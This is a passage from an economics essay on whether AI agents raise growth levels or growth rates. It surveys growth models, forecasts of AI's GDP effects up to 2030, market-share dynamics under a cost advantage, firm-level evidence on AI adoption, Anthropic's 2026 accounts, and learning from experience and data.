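A small example shows how this keeps α down. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks done by machines and half on tasks done by people, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If machines then become ten times cheaper to use, people buy more of what machines make, but less than ten times as much, so the machines' share of spending falls from 50% to 24%. Automating new tasks raises capital's share, while improving the machines on old tasks lowers it. Aghion and colleagues show that these two effects can cancel out, keeping growth steady and the capital share well below 100% even when automation is nearly complete.

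The work that still needs humans limits how much output can rise. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula used above for software releases gives the same figure if the elasticity is 0.2, but it holds constant the effort devoted to the other tasks. If all the displaced workers could move to the other half of the economy and be equally productive there, the same elasticity would imply a gain of nearly 140%. A low estimate like this therefore depends on where displaced workers go, as well as on how much the remaining human work limits output.

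*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much bottlenecks have mattered. It splits American productivity growth into improvements in machines, improvements in workers and everything else, and estimates that machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than the other two combined. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines improved at their actual pace, the paper estimates that almost all growth in total factor productivity in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because people would still have done the rest of the work by hand.

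In their account, automating a task yields no immediate gain, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves slowly. For agents, this implies that a country's benefit should build up over the years after adoption, provided the agents keep getting better.

Jones and Tonetti also projected their model forward, with AI automating research as well as production. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5% or more in every case they consider, but very slowly. Output is 4% above its steady-growth path by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They describe these numbers as very preliminary. The least reliable input is the share of tasks automated in each period, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT. The projection also bases its pace on past automation, so it isn't evidence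 that AI will automate work no faster than earlier machines did. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious constraint.

### If machines could do everything

In one version of Jones and Tonetti's projection, machines take over every task, which removes the bottleneck. Capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. In another version, people keep a small set of tasks forever, labour's share rises to 100%, and long-run growth falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The outcome depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks, but output per person looks much the same in both versions for the first 75 years. Anyone deciding now whether to deploy agents therefore could not tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

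Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models in which machines do become good substitutes for labour. In the simplest case output is

Y = A·K + B·L

where A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and B is the productivity of a worker. Workers still add to output, but nothing depends on them. Capital grows by building more of itself, and labour's share falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production in this way would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might not.

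The size of the increase depends on A, the output per unit of capital. In the earlier example, full automation with A still at 0.32 leaves growth at 3%. With 25% saved and 5% lost to wear, growth of 10% requires an A of 0.6, and growth of 30% requires 1.4. Faster growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and are cheap enough to reproduce quickly. If A keeps rising, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Trammell and Korinek show that falling saving would not prevent this acceleration under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. It would do so only if people became less and less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

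Full automation can also come about without a sudden technical breakthrough. Suppose a machine can do any job but is expensive. As a country accumulates ordinary capital, wages rise, and eventually the machine becomes worth buying. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, this happens when capital per worker exceeds the machine's price multiplied by α/(1 − α). If α is one third, a country with $300,000 of capital per worker would start building these machines once they cost less than $600,000 each.

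Growth could also speed up before machines do everything. If machines can build machines without human help, the capital stock can grow quickly while restaurants and hospitals still need staff. Whether people consume much more as a result depends on how easily those businesses can replace workers with capital. If they can't, consumption grows little faster than before, even as factories and data centres multiply.

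Natural resources are another possible limit. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5%. If that share stays fixed at 5% while machines replace all labour, the capital share rises from 33% to 95%. With productivity growth of 1%, the formula g/(1 − α) then gives long-run growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. Growth can approach that rate extremely slowly. With the saving, depreciation and output per unit of capital used above, it would begin just below 4% and take about 55 years to reach 8%, or less time if machines improved.

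Other work on full automation gives similarly high estimates of growth. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) summarises simulations by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out a tenfold increase in growth. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2026) reviews a model by Pascual Restrepo in which growth comes to depend on the supply of computing power rather than on human labour. All of these results depend on automation that agents have not yet achieved.

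### The forecasts of September 2026

The models of full automation are of little use for predicting the next few years, when AI will do only some tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the period up to 2030 and was published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Its three scenarios show what different assumptions imply for the United States, with no probabilities attached.

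| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
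| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The earlier figure of a 13.4% gain in total factor productivity comes from the extreme scenario. GDP rises by much more because of the reinvestment loop, which here runs much faster than Solow's half-life of 13 years implies. Firms want more capital for the tasks that AI has taken over, and the model assumes that investors supply 3% more capital for every 1% rise in its rental price.

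The model separates AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them, so it can also be used to compare agents with non-agentic AI. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of the economy's labour tasks (30% times 40%). Suppose investors supply unlimited capital at the usual return. By the model's approximate formula, output would then rise by about 5.5% if AI only assisted workers, and by 10% if it replaced the worker in three quarters of its uses, although the cost saving per task is the same. When an agent takes over a task, the task's entire cost moves from wages to capital, so the economy needs more capital and produces more. Agents could thus have a premium of about 4% in output even if they were no better than assistants at any single task, but someone would have to save to pay for the capital behind this part of the premium.

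The 15.4% is a transitional rate, because in this model AI can affect at most the 62% of labour tasks that are cognitive. Once AI does all of these tasks, growth from further adoption ends, though AI could still get better at them. Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030, when the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because in their model research does not speed up automation.

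Moll and Imas (2026) published *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* on the day that Anthropic's scenarios came out, and their answer was "Probably not." They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. That would still be a huge change, since an economy growing at 4.7% doubles in 15 years. Moll and a partner had already bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others that American GDP per head will not rise by 15% in any single year through 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the probability of such a year is 20%, so they could take the bet without thinking such a year likely.

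Moll and Imas accept that full automation could in theory make growth explode, and that a slightly extended Solow model can show this. They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending on what machines produce, rather than on things that still need human work or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to be willing to invest. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy the gains. Finally, AI has to automate research and make technology advance explosively.

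In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% with hardly any contribution from faster research, which suggests that the last condition is too strict for a short burst of growth. But the scenario assumes that the AI itself improves rapidly, and that improvement may come from automated AI research.

The extreme scenario differs from Moll and Imas's baseline mainly in its assumption about how quickly automation spreads. The substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4% in 2030, is close to their range. It has the same elasticity between tasks and the same supply of capital as the extreme one, but AI performs 12% of labour tasks instead of 30%, and each use saves less. Changing the supply of capital matters less. When Korinek and colleagues varied it from scarce to unlimited, the gain in GDP ranged from 6.4% to 10.0% in the substantial scenario and from 21.3% to 43.3% in the extreme one, so the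 ranges don't overlap. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that growth in its own model can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Partial automation can therefore produce very fast growth if it happens within a few years.

The amount of investment the extreme scenario requires is hard to believe, though. Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output. Making it 56% larger takes extra capital worth nearly two years of output, almost all of it added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That means investing more than half of a normal year's GDP annually, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year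 or two. Even their run with scarce capital would need extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

Most forecasters expect an outcome closer to the modest scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts.

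One very fast year would not refute Moll and Imas's view of the longer run. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026. If growth then immediately fell back to 2%, it would average 3.8% over the 15 years to 2041, below their baseline. Such a sudden slowdown is unlikely when half of all cognitive work is still left for AI to take over. But the economy would have to be about four times its 2026 size by 2041 for growth to average 10% a year.

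## Reinvestment and market share in a firm

When a whole country reinvests its gains from agents, capital grows faster than the workforce, and each round of reinvestment adds less output. A single firm does not face that limit, because it can hire workers from other firms and buy machines at the going price. If it doubles its staff, equipment and buildings, it can roughly double its output. It stops growing when it runs out of customers to win.

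### From lower costs to a larger share

Suppose agents let firm A make a product for $80 that costs its rivals $100, a cost advantage of 20%. (This takes a productivity premium of 25%, because 1/1.25 = 0.8.) The market price is $100, which just covers the rivals' costs, including a normal return to their investors. A can charge less than $100 and take customers from its rivals, or keep charging $100 and spend the extra profit on expansion. It can also split the $20, but each dollar it takes off the price leaves a dollar less per sale for expansion. If A cuts its price to $80, it will attract customers but have no extra profit to pay for the capacity to serve them.

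For a firm that expands out of its own profits,

extra growth per year = extra margin × fraction reinvested ÷ capital needed per dollar of annual sales

If A has an extra margin of 20%, reinvests half of it and needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of annual sales, its capacity grows ten percentage points a year faster than its rivals'. If it needed only 50 cents of capital per dollar of sales, the difference would be twenty points. A still has to find buyers for the extra output, so in practice it also needs a slightly lower price or a better product.

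Evolutionary economists, who study industries as populations of competing firms, cover both routes with the replicator equation. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, give a version for yearly data. In continuous time, and in its simplest form, it is

ds/dt = φ · s · (E − Ē)

where s is a firm's market share, E its efficiency and Ē the average efficiency of all firms in the market, weighted by their shares. The number φ measures how strongly shares respond to differences in efficiency. A firm above the average gains share, and a firm below it loses share.

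Now let A's rivals all be alike, and let A be more efficient than they are by an amount d. The average includes A itself, so A's lead over the average is only (1 − s)·d, and the equation becomes

ds/dt = φ · d · s · (1 − s)

This is the earlier formula for the yearly change in share, with φ·d in place of the growth differential Δg. A constant cost advantage therefore makes A grow faster than its rivals as long as it has rivals to take customers from.

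With d at 20% and φ at 0.5, the odds of A's share grow by 10% a year. To go from 25% of the market to 50%, A has to triple its odds, from one third to one. That takes ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years.

| Year | A's share | A's cost lead over its rivals | A's cost lead over the market average | A's sales growth minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 15% | 7.5 points |
| 11 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5.0 points |
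| 20 | 71% | 20% | 5.8% | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 87% | 20% | 2.6% | 1.3 points |
| 40 | 95% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |

A's lead over its rivals stays constant, but as A takes over the market, its growth rate and the market's converge. A ends up with nearly four times its original share and grows only as fast as the market. The level effect on cost has therefore produced a much larger level effect on sales.

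For a small firm, the temporary phase can last decades. Starting from 1% of the market, A would outgrow the market by more than nine percentage points a year for two decades and would take 46 years to reach half the market. Its sales over those two decades would appear to show a growth effect.

So a firm can come to dominate one market without any lasting growth effect, contrary to the simple claim that dominance requires one, provided its cost advantage lasts. If the rivals closed the gap after five years, A's market share would stop rising at 35%. A firm that has won its market can outgrow the economy only by entering other markets, where its advantage may be smaller.

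How long this takes depends equally on φ and on the size of A's advantage. If buyers always choose the cheapest seller, φ is very large and A could take over the market within months. If customers are loyal or the products differ, φ is close to zero and A earns high profits on a stable share. At a φ of 0.05, A would take 110 years to go from 25% to 50% of the market. With the premium of just under 7% from the earlier example of agents and assistants, the same gain would take more than 30 years even at a φ of 0.5.

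### How productivity and growth relate in practice

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) tested both routes in *Corporate performances and market selection*, using data on manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy (1991 to 2004) and France (1989 to 2004). Within narrow industries such as footwear or machine tools, they compared each firm's productivity with its profit margin and sales growth.

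More productive firms clearly earned higher margins, but most did not turn them into faster growth. On average across industries, productivity accounted for about 35% of the variation in margins that the statistical model could explain in Italy, and about 42% in France. It typically accounted for less than 5% of the variation in sales growth, and profit margins accounted for no more. Delay alone does not explain the weak link to growth, because even when Bottazzi and colleagues averaged the figures over periods of four or five years, the link was statistically insignificant in about half the industries.

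Productivity can matter to an individual firm's growth even if it explains little of the variation in growth between firms, because many other things also move sales. In the French data that Dosi and colleagues used, the standard deviation of annual sales growth is about 20%, and a firm one standard deviation above average in productivity is about 65% more productive than average. If productivity explains 5% of the variation in growth, such a firm grows about 4.5 percentage points a year faster than average. Firm A, with a premium of 25%, would grow about two points faster. At that rate, A would need about 55 years, instead of 11, to go from a quarter of the market to half. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples.

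A φ of 0.5 would also imply differences in firms' growth rates that do not exist. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. If their costs differed in the same proportion, the more productive firm would outgrow the other by more than 30 percentage points a year.

Dosi and colleagues studied data from 2000 to 2007 on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median industry, and nearly all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. A firm whose productivity rose by 1% typically sold about 0.2% more that year, and the extra growth did not continue.

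This is a problem for the replicator equation, in which a firm that is 25% more productive keeps gaining share year after year. In the manufacturing data, the same firm would see a one-time sales gain of about 4.5%. To keep growing two points a year faster than its rivals, it would have to raise its productivity ten points a year faster than they do. Agents that improve with every release could make that possible for a while, but only if the rivals don't get the same releases.

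Dosi and colleagues also split each industry's productivity growth into improvement inside firms and the movement of workers towards more productive firms. In the median industry, this movement contributed 10% or less of productivity growth in all four countries, and its contribution was slightly negative in Germany. Britain and the United States, where competition is supposedly tougher, had results much like France's. Among firms with fewer than 250 employees, competition seemed to hurt inefficient firms somewhat more, especially in Britain and the United States.

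Neither study could track firms that opened or closed, so both miss much of competition's effect if it works mainly by driving the worst firms out of business. The other likely errors would overstate the link between productivity and sales. Dosi and colleagues point out that factors they could not control for, such as research spending, probably raise both, which would make the true link even weaker than it looks.

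The two groups offer several explanations, one of which is that an industry consists of many separate markets. Fiat and Ferrari both make cars, but they don't compete for the same buyers, so the difference in their productivity doesn't predict which will grow faster. If Fiat becomes more efficient, though, it can take customers from other makers of small cars. This would explain why a firm's growth depends on changes in its productivity rather than on the level, and the replicator equation could still hold within each separate market.

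Another explanation is that both studies measure productivity as value added per worker, which depends on prices as well as on how much a firm produces. A firm that passes its savings on to customers through lower prices will look less productive than one that keeps them, even as it gains market share. The studies may therefore miss part of the price route.

Bottazzi and colleagues also think that managers are largely free to choose whether to expand. Many settle for a satisfactory profit, and competition is often too weak to force them to do more. If this is the main reason, the averages are a poor guide to how fast a determined firm could grow. One that put its whole cost advantage into lower prices and new capacity might grow far faster than the typical manufacturer in the sample.

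### Growth among firms that adopted AI

Firms that adopt AI are often already larger and faster-growing than others, so simply comparing their growth with that of other firms overstates AI's effect.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied American public companies between 2010 and 2018, before generative AI. They measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its workers whose résumés showed AI skills. Companies where that share rose by one standard deviation more had an extra 19.5% growth in sales over the eight years, or about 2.2% a year, and an extra 18.1% growth in employment.

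Since sales and staff grew almost equally, output per worker hardly changed, and Babina and colleagues found no effect on total factor productivity. The growth came from new products, which showed up in trademarks and product patents. Cheaper production, the starting point of both routes in the replicator equation, apparently contributed little. The effect on growth was much stronger among companies that were already large, possibly because they had more data, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

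The study deals with the selection problem better than most. Companies that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their growth picked up only two to three years afterwards. Babina and colleagues also looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. These companies found it easier to hire AI specialists once the field took off, and they invested more in AI and grew more. This supports a causal effect, though companies with such recruiting ties may also differ in other ways.

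A follow-up by Babina, He and Jiang (2026), *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, did find an effect on productivity, but only in recent years. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that between 2018 and 2024, firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more in total factor productivity. That is roughly one point a year. Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gain to organisation capital, the durable knowledge that a firm builds into its systems, data and routines. They classify 58% of AI jobs as helping to build it, compared with 31% of other jobs.

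If sales responded to productivity as they did among the manufacturers, an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would add only about 0.2 points to annual sales growth. At that rate, a firm would take more than 500 years to go from 25% of a market to 50%. At the 2.2% a year in the earlier Babina study, it would take about 50 years. On these numbers, a firm that wants to take over its market should use its agents to develop new products before using them to cut costs.

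The productivity result does not show whether AI has a level effect or a growth effect. The companies that kept adding AI staff gained most, so their growth could be a series of one-time gains. The measure also leaves out firms that rent agents from a supplier and employ no AI specialists. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that data on building AI capability can lead to different conclusions from data on buying it. Babina also notes that the gains were especially strong at firms that started with little organisation capital, which would tend to narrow the gaps between firms.

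*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) identifies AI use from the conference calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. From a sample of 13,331 listed companies around the world, it matches 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that were similar in size, profitability and past growth. Since late 2022, the adopters' revenue has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster, which is well within the margin of error. Their revenue per employee has grown 1.6 points faster and their profit margins are about two points higher, both at the edge of statistical significance. The margin result is less reliable because the adopters' margins were already following a different trend before they adopted AI. Bottazzi and colleagues found a similar pattern decades earlier, with efficiency raising profits but barely affecting sales growth.

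Data from a vendor look more favourable. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, to identify when 21,559 American firms began to pay for AI. Two Ramp employees wrote it with an economist at Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Among the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee, headcount over the first two years was about 10% higher than at firms that would later spend as heavily but had not yet adopted. Lighter spenders showed no significant change.

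Comparing adopters with later adopters removes some of the selection problem, since both groups eventually chose AI, but timing can still bias the comparison because a firm about to expand may buy AI as part of the same plan. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector. Headcount is an imperfect measure of success for a technology that can replace staff, and Rice and Guerrini found that adopters' headcount has grown more slowly since late 2022.

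Adopting AI can put a firm behind at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that one standard deviation more AI use went with 1.3% lower total factor productivity in the short run. Inventories of half-finished goods rose and older factories gave up management practices that had worked, so the loss was real and not just the accounting problem behind the productivity J-curve. Early adopters that survived this phase later grew faster than other firms, though their average looks better because it excludes the adopters that failed. In the replicator equation, a firm in this early phase is below the market average and loses share, so it needs savings or patient investors to survive.

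### Expansion on other people's money

Most adopters do not need much capital to use more AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm in their survey of executives added little capital per worker, which they take as a sign that firms mostly rent AI. A firm that pays by subscription can expand its use of agents without first saving up for machines, though the suppliers of AI do need them.

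Anthropic, which sells AI models and agents, filed its latest accounts in November 2026 in preparation for a stock market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity (nearly 30% of revenue), rented on short contracts at prices well above its long-term rates, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

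Anthropic can expand despite an operating loss because it can easily raise money from outside. The formula for growth out of profits, which implies that a loss-making firm cannot expand, applies only to firms that lack this option. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September. Its operations lost about $1.3 billion over the first nine months of the year, so this money must have come largely from investors and lenders, who are paying for growth now because they expect profits later.

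Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of the capacity will serve customers, and some will train better models, which may add a technological lead to its commercial one.

Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, though higher usage more than made up for it. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be one reason for the lower prices. If so, the discounts may have helped keep customers rather than win new ones. The accounts do not show whether Anthropic's market share rose.

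Anthropic is also an unusual case because it sells AI, so its growth mostly reflects other firms' demand and is weak evidence about what a firm gains by using agents itself. That growth has begun to slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter can't last, because it would bring annual revenue to nearly $7 trillion within three years. The spending commitments do not shrink if growth stops early. They run for about two decades, and paying them in equal instalments would take $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

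## Learning from use

So far, firm A's cost advantage has been fixed. It could grow if agents improve with experience, because the firm that deploys them first also starts gaining experience first. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a loop in which more users generate more data, more data improve the AI, and better AI attracts more users. It adds that rivals often cannot easily copy or buy such data. This loop has a growth effect only if experience keeps raising productivity at an undiminished percentage rate. For A's cost advantage to keep growing, firm B must also be unable to learn as fast as A.

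### The experience curve

Economists call the older version of this idea learning by doing. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), as Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Each doubling of cumulative output cut the labour per airframe by about 21%. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) modelled this learning as a source of economic growth.

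The general formula, known as the experience curve, is

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

With b at 0.32, cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. If firm A has made twice as many units as firm B, its cost is 20% lower. If both firms' cumulative output then grows by 10% a year, both costs fall by 3% a year, and A's stays 20% below B's. Learning makes both firms more productive every year, but A's lead is a level effect.

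The cost advantage from a head start alone shrinks over time. Suppose producer A starts two years before producer B and both make 100 units a year. After B's first year, A has three times B's experience and its unit cost is 30% lower than B's. After B's tenth year, A has only 1.2 times B's experience and its unit cost is 6% lower.

The lead widens only if A's experience keeps growing faster than B's, which can happen if lower costs bring A more sales. Suppose A has twice B's experience and twice its sales, and B's output grows by 10% a year. If market shares respond to cost as strongly as in the earlier example (φ = 0.5), A's sales at first grow ten percentage points a year faster than B's. After about 12 years, A has four times B's experience and its costs are 36% lower than B's. With the much weaker response found among manufacturers, A takes more than 35 years to reach the same lead. The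 advantage compounds in this example, but only while A can still win customers and both firms can still learn.

### Learning that runs out

The experience curve sets no limit on improvement, but most real processes have one. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, model a worker looking for the best way to do a job, such as the right speed for a production line. Each attempt gives a noisy clue, mistakes shrink with practice, and productivity approaches a ceiling. The gains before that point can be very large. In an 1899 study, Morse code operators were four or five times as productive after ten months as in their first month. Jovanovic and Nyarko still classify such gains as level effects and attribute long-run growth to invention.

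A limit on learning also eventually removes the leader's advantage. If cost falls by 20% per doubling but cannot fall below 41% of its starting value, learning ends after four doublings. A reaches that floor first, but once B reaches it, their costs are equal. In Alwyn Young's 1993 growth model, learning on each product runs out, so growth continues only if inventors keep supplying new products to learn on. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow had earlier concluded from psychology that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Developers probably learn very little from an agent's millionth routine refund.

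Experience can also lose value or spread to other firms. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that the value of a firm's experience declines over time and that only part of it carries over to the next generation of aircraft. A firm that replaces the AI model behind its agents may face the same problem, although it can train the new model on the old records. The spread of experience to other firms matters more for the contest between A and B. In Arrow's theory, as Jovanovic and Nyarko point out, every firm in the economy learns from each firm's production, so no firm gains a lead.

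### Data that improve predictions

Farboodi and Veldkamp apply similar reasoning to data in *A Model of the Data Economy* (2026). Firms in their model use data to predict something that matters to the business, such as demand or delivery times. Each sale generates more data, better predictions raise the quality of the product, and higher quality makes it worthwhile to produce and sell more. In a simple version,

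expected quality = Ā − learnable error − unlearnable error

where Ā is the quality that perfect prediction would allow and the errors are average squared errors. More data reduce the learnable error, but it can't fall below zero.

Suppose Ā is 100, the learnable error is 40 and the unlearnable error is 10, so quality is 50. Doubling the firm's precision halves the learnable error and raises quality to 70. The next two doublings raise it to 80 and 85, and no amount of data raises it above 90. A firm with twice its rival's precision therefore starts with a 40% advantage (70 against 50), but if it keeps twice the precision, its advantage falls to about 3% by the time the rival reaches 85 (87.5 against 85).

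Data can still produce fast growth for a while. A new firm with few customers collects little data, which keeps its product poor and its sales low, so it may sell at a loss to collect more. Once it has enough data, growth speeds up because a better product brings more sales, which bring more data. Growth later slows as the firm's predictions approach the limit of their accuracy, so it follows an S-shaped curve. Old data also lose value as markets change, and eventually the firm's new data only replace what has gone out of date.

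Farboodi and Veldkamp show that data alone could sustain growth only if perfect prediction made infinite output possible and nothing that matters to production were truly random. They consider both conditions at odds with most economic theories.

Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for data that feed into research. In the ordinary version of their model, the stock of data determines how good the product is, but in the research version it determines how much the product improves each year. These improvements accumulate, so even a constant stock of data can make the product better every year. This produces a growth effect if each improvement is a fixed percentage. If each adds a fixed amount, output rises forever but its growth rate shrinks. The exception assumes that records of everyday transactions can lead to new technology, which Farboodi and Veldkamp do not test.

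Data can have a large effect on market share even when its returns diminish, because customers may respond strongly to small differences in quality. In the simulations of *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), two firms learn from their own users while competing for them, and even a small initial data advantage leads to a large difference in market share. The firm that is behind loses users and the chance to learn from them. In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) find that the outcome depends on how quickly learning levels off and on whether a firm learns across all its users or separately about each one. In *Is knowledge power?* they conclude that learning from data does not guarantee lasting barriers to rivals.

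### Work that automates more work

Better predictions improve the way a firm does its existing work. Data from agents and workers could also let machines take over new tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build this into a model of a whole economy. In their model the productivity of machines at a task is

f · D^η

where D is the data collected so far on that task, f a constant and η a number between zero and one. Every unit of work adds to D, whether a person or a machine does it. With η at 0.2, the value in their simulations, doubling the data raises productivity by 15%. Firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply than people.

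Capital in the model is fixed at first, so machines produce more only because they have more data. Since η is below one, doubling the data less than doubles output. Data and productivity eventually grow as powers of time, t^(1/(1 − η)) and t^(η/(1 − η)) respectively, rather than exponentially.

The share of tasks left to people falls in step with that productivity. When tasks need each other, output per task has to stay roughly balanced. If machines double their output per task, the same workforce has to concentrate on about half as many tasks to keep up. The share left to people is therefore proportional to

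t^(−η/(1 − η))

With η at 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the share of tasks people do halves each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold. If people still did 40% of tasks after ten years, they would do 20% after 160 years and 10% after 2,560. With η at 0.5, they would reach 20% after 20 years and 10% after 40. This slow decline begins only once new data outweigh the data that existed at the start. Before that, automation can be fast, and in one of the paper's illustrations it slows only once machines do about 95% of tasks. Output keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

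Data from one task may help with others, as when training on code improves general reasoning. If such spillovers double the data available for every task and η is 0.2, productivity rises by 15% at once, and by 19% in the long run because the extra output generates more data. The exponent on time does not change, so stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost but no lasting acceleration. Farboodi and colleagues find a bigger role for spillovers when tasks can easily replace one another. Capital then flows to the tasks that already have the most data, and automation stalls unless spillovers connect all tasks, in which case machines eventually perform every task.

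Adding reinvestment to this model makes the growth rate itself rise, because more capital produces more data and more data raise output per unit of capital. In the earlier example of full automation, output per unit of capital was constant, so growth was too. The table uses the earlier saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5% and initial output of 0.32 per unit of capital, and compares the result with the prediction example.

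| Data or precision relative to the start | Quality in the prediction example | Machine productivity with η = 0.2 | Yearly growth of capital with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 140 | 115 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 160 | 132 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 170 | 152 | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 180 | No limit | No limit |

Each doubling of data also takes less time than the one before, and mathematically, output becomes infinite in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues get this result however steeply returns to data diminish, as long as η is above zero.

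Real output cannot become infinite, so some assumption must fail eventually. Farboodi and colleagues assume that data never go out of date and that productivity has no ceiling, the opposite of what the prediction model assumes. They justify the lack of a ceiling with the finding that AI models' errors fall as a power of the amount of training data, and they treat productivity as the inverse of error, which they call a substantial assumption. An agent whose failure rate falls from 10% to 1% makes ten times fewer errors but completes only 10% more work. The inverse rule fits better when a person has to deal with every failure, because a tenfold drop in failures lets one person look after ten times as many agents. But this gain ends once human help is a negligible part of the cost.

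The model is also of little use for predicting who gets ahead, because it assumes that producers share all their data freely. If countries A and B each kept their own data but were otherwise alike, the effect of A's head start would depend on reinvestment. If capital were fixed, new data would gradually outweigh the initial difference and B would catch up. If reinvestment made growth explosive, A would accelerate first and the gap would widen enormously before B reached the same stage.

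### What autonomy adds

Developers can learn from use even when an AI system isn't autonomous. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and lets them accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses programmers' responses to the suggestions to train new versions, and each round takes about two hours. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Firm B, which holds back from autonomy, can therefore run a learning loop too.

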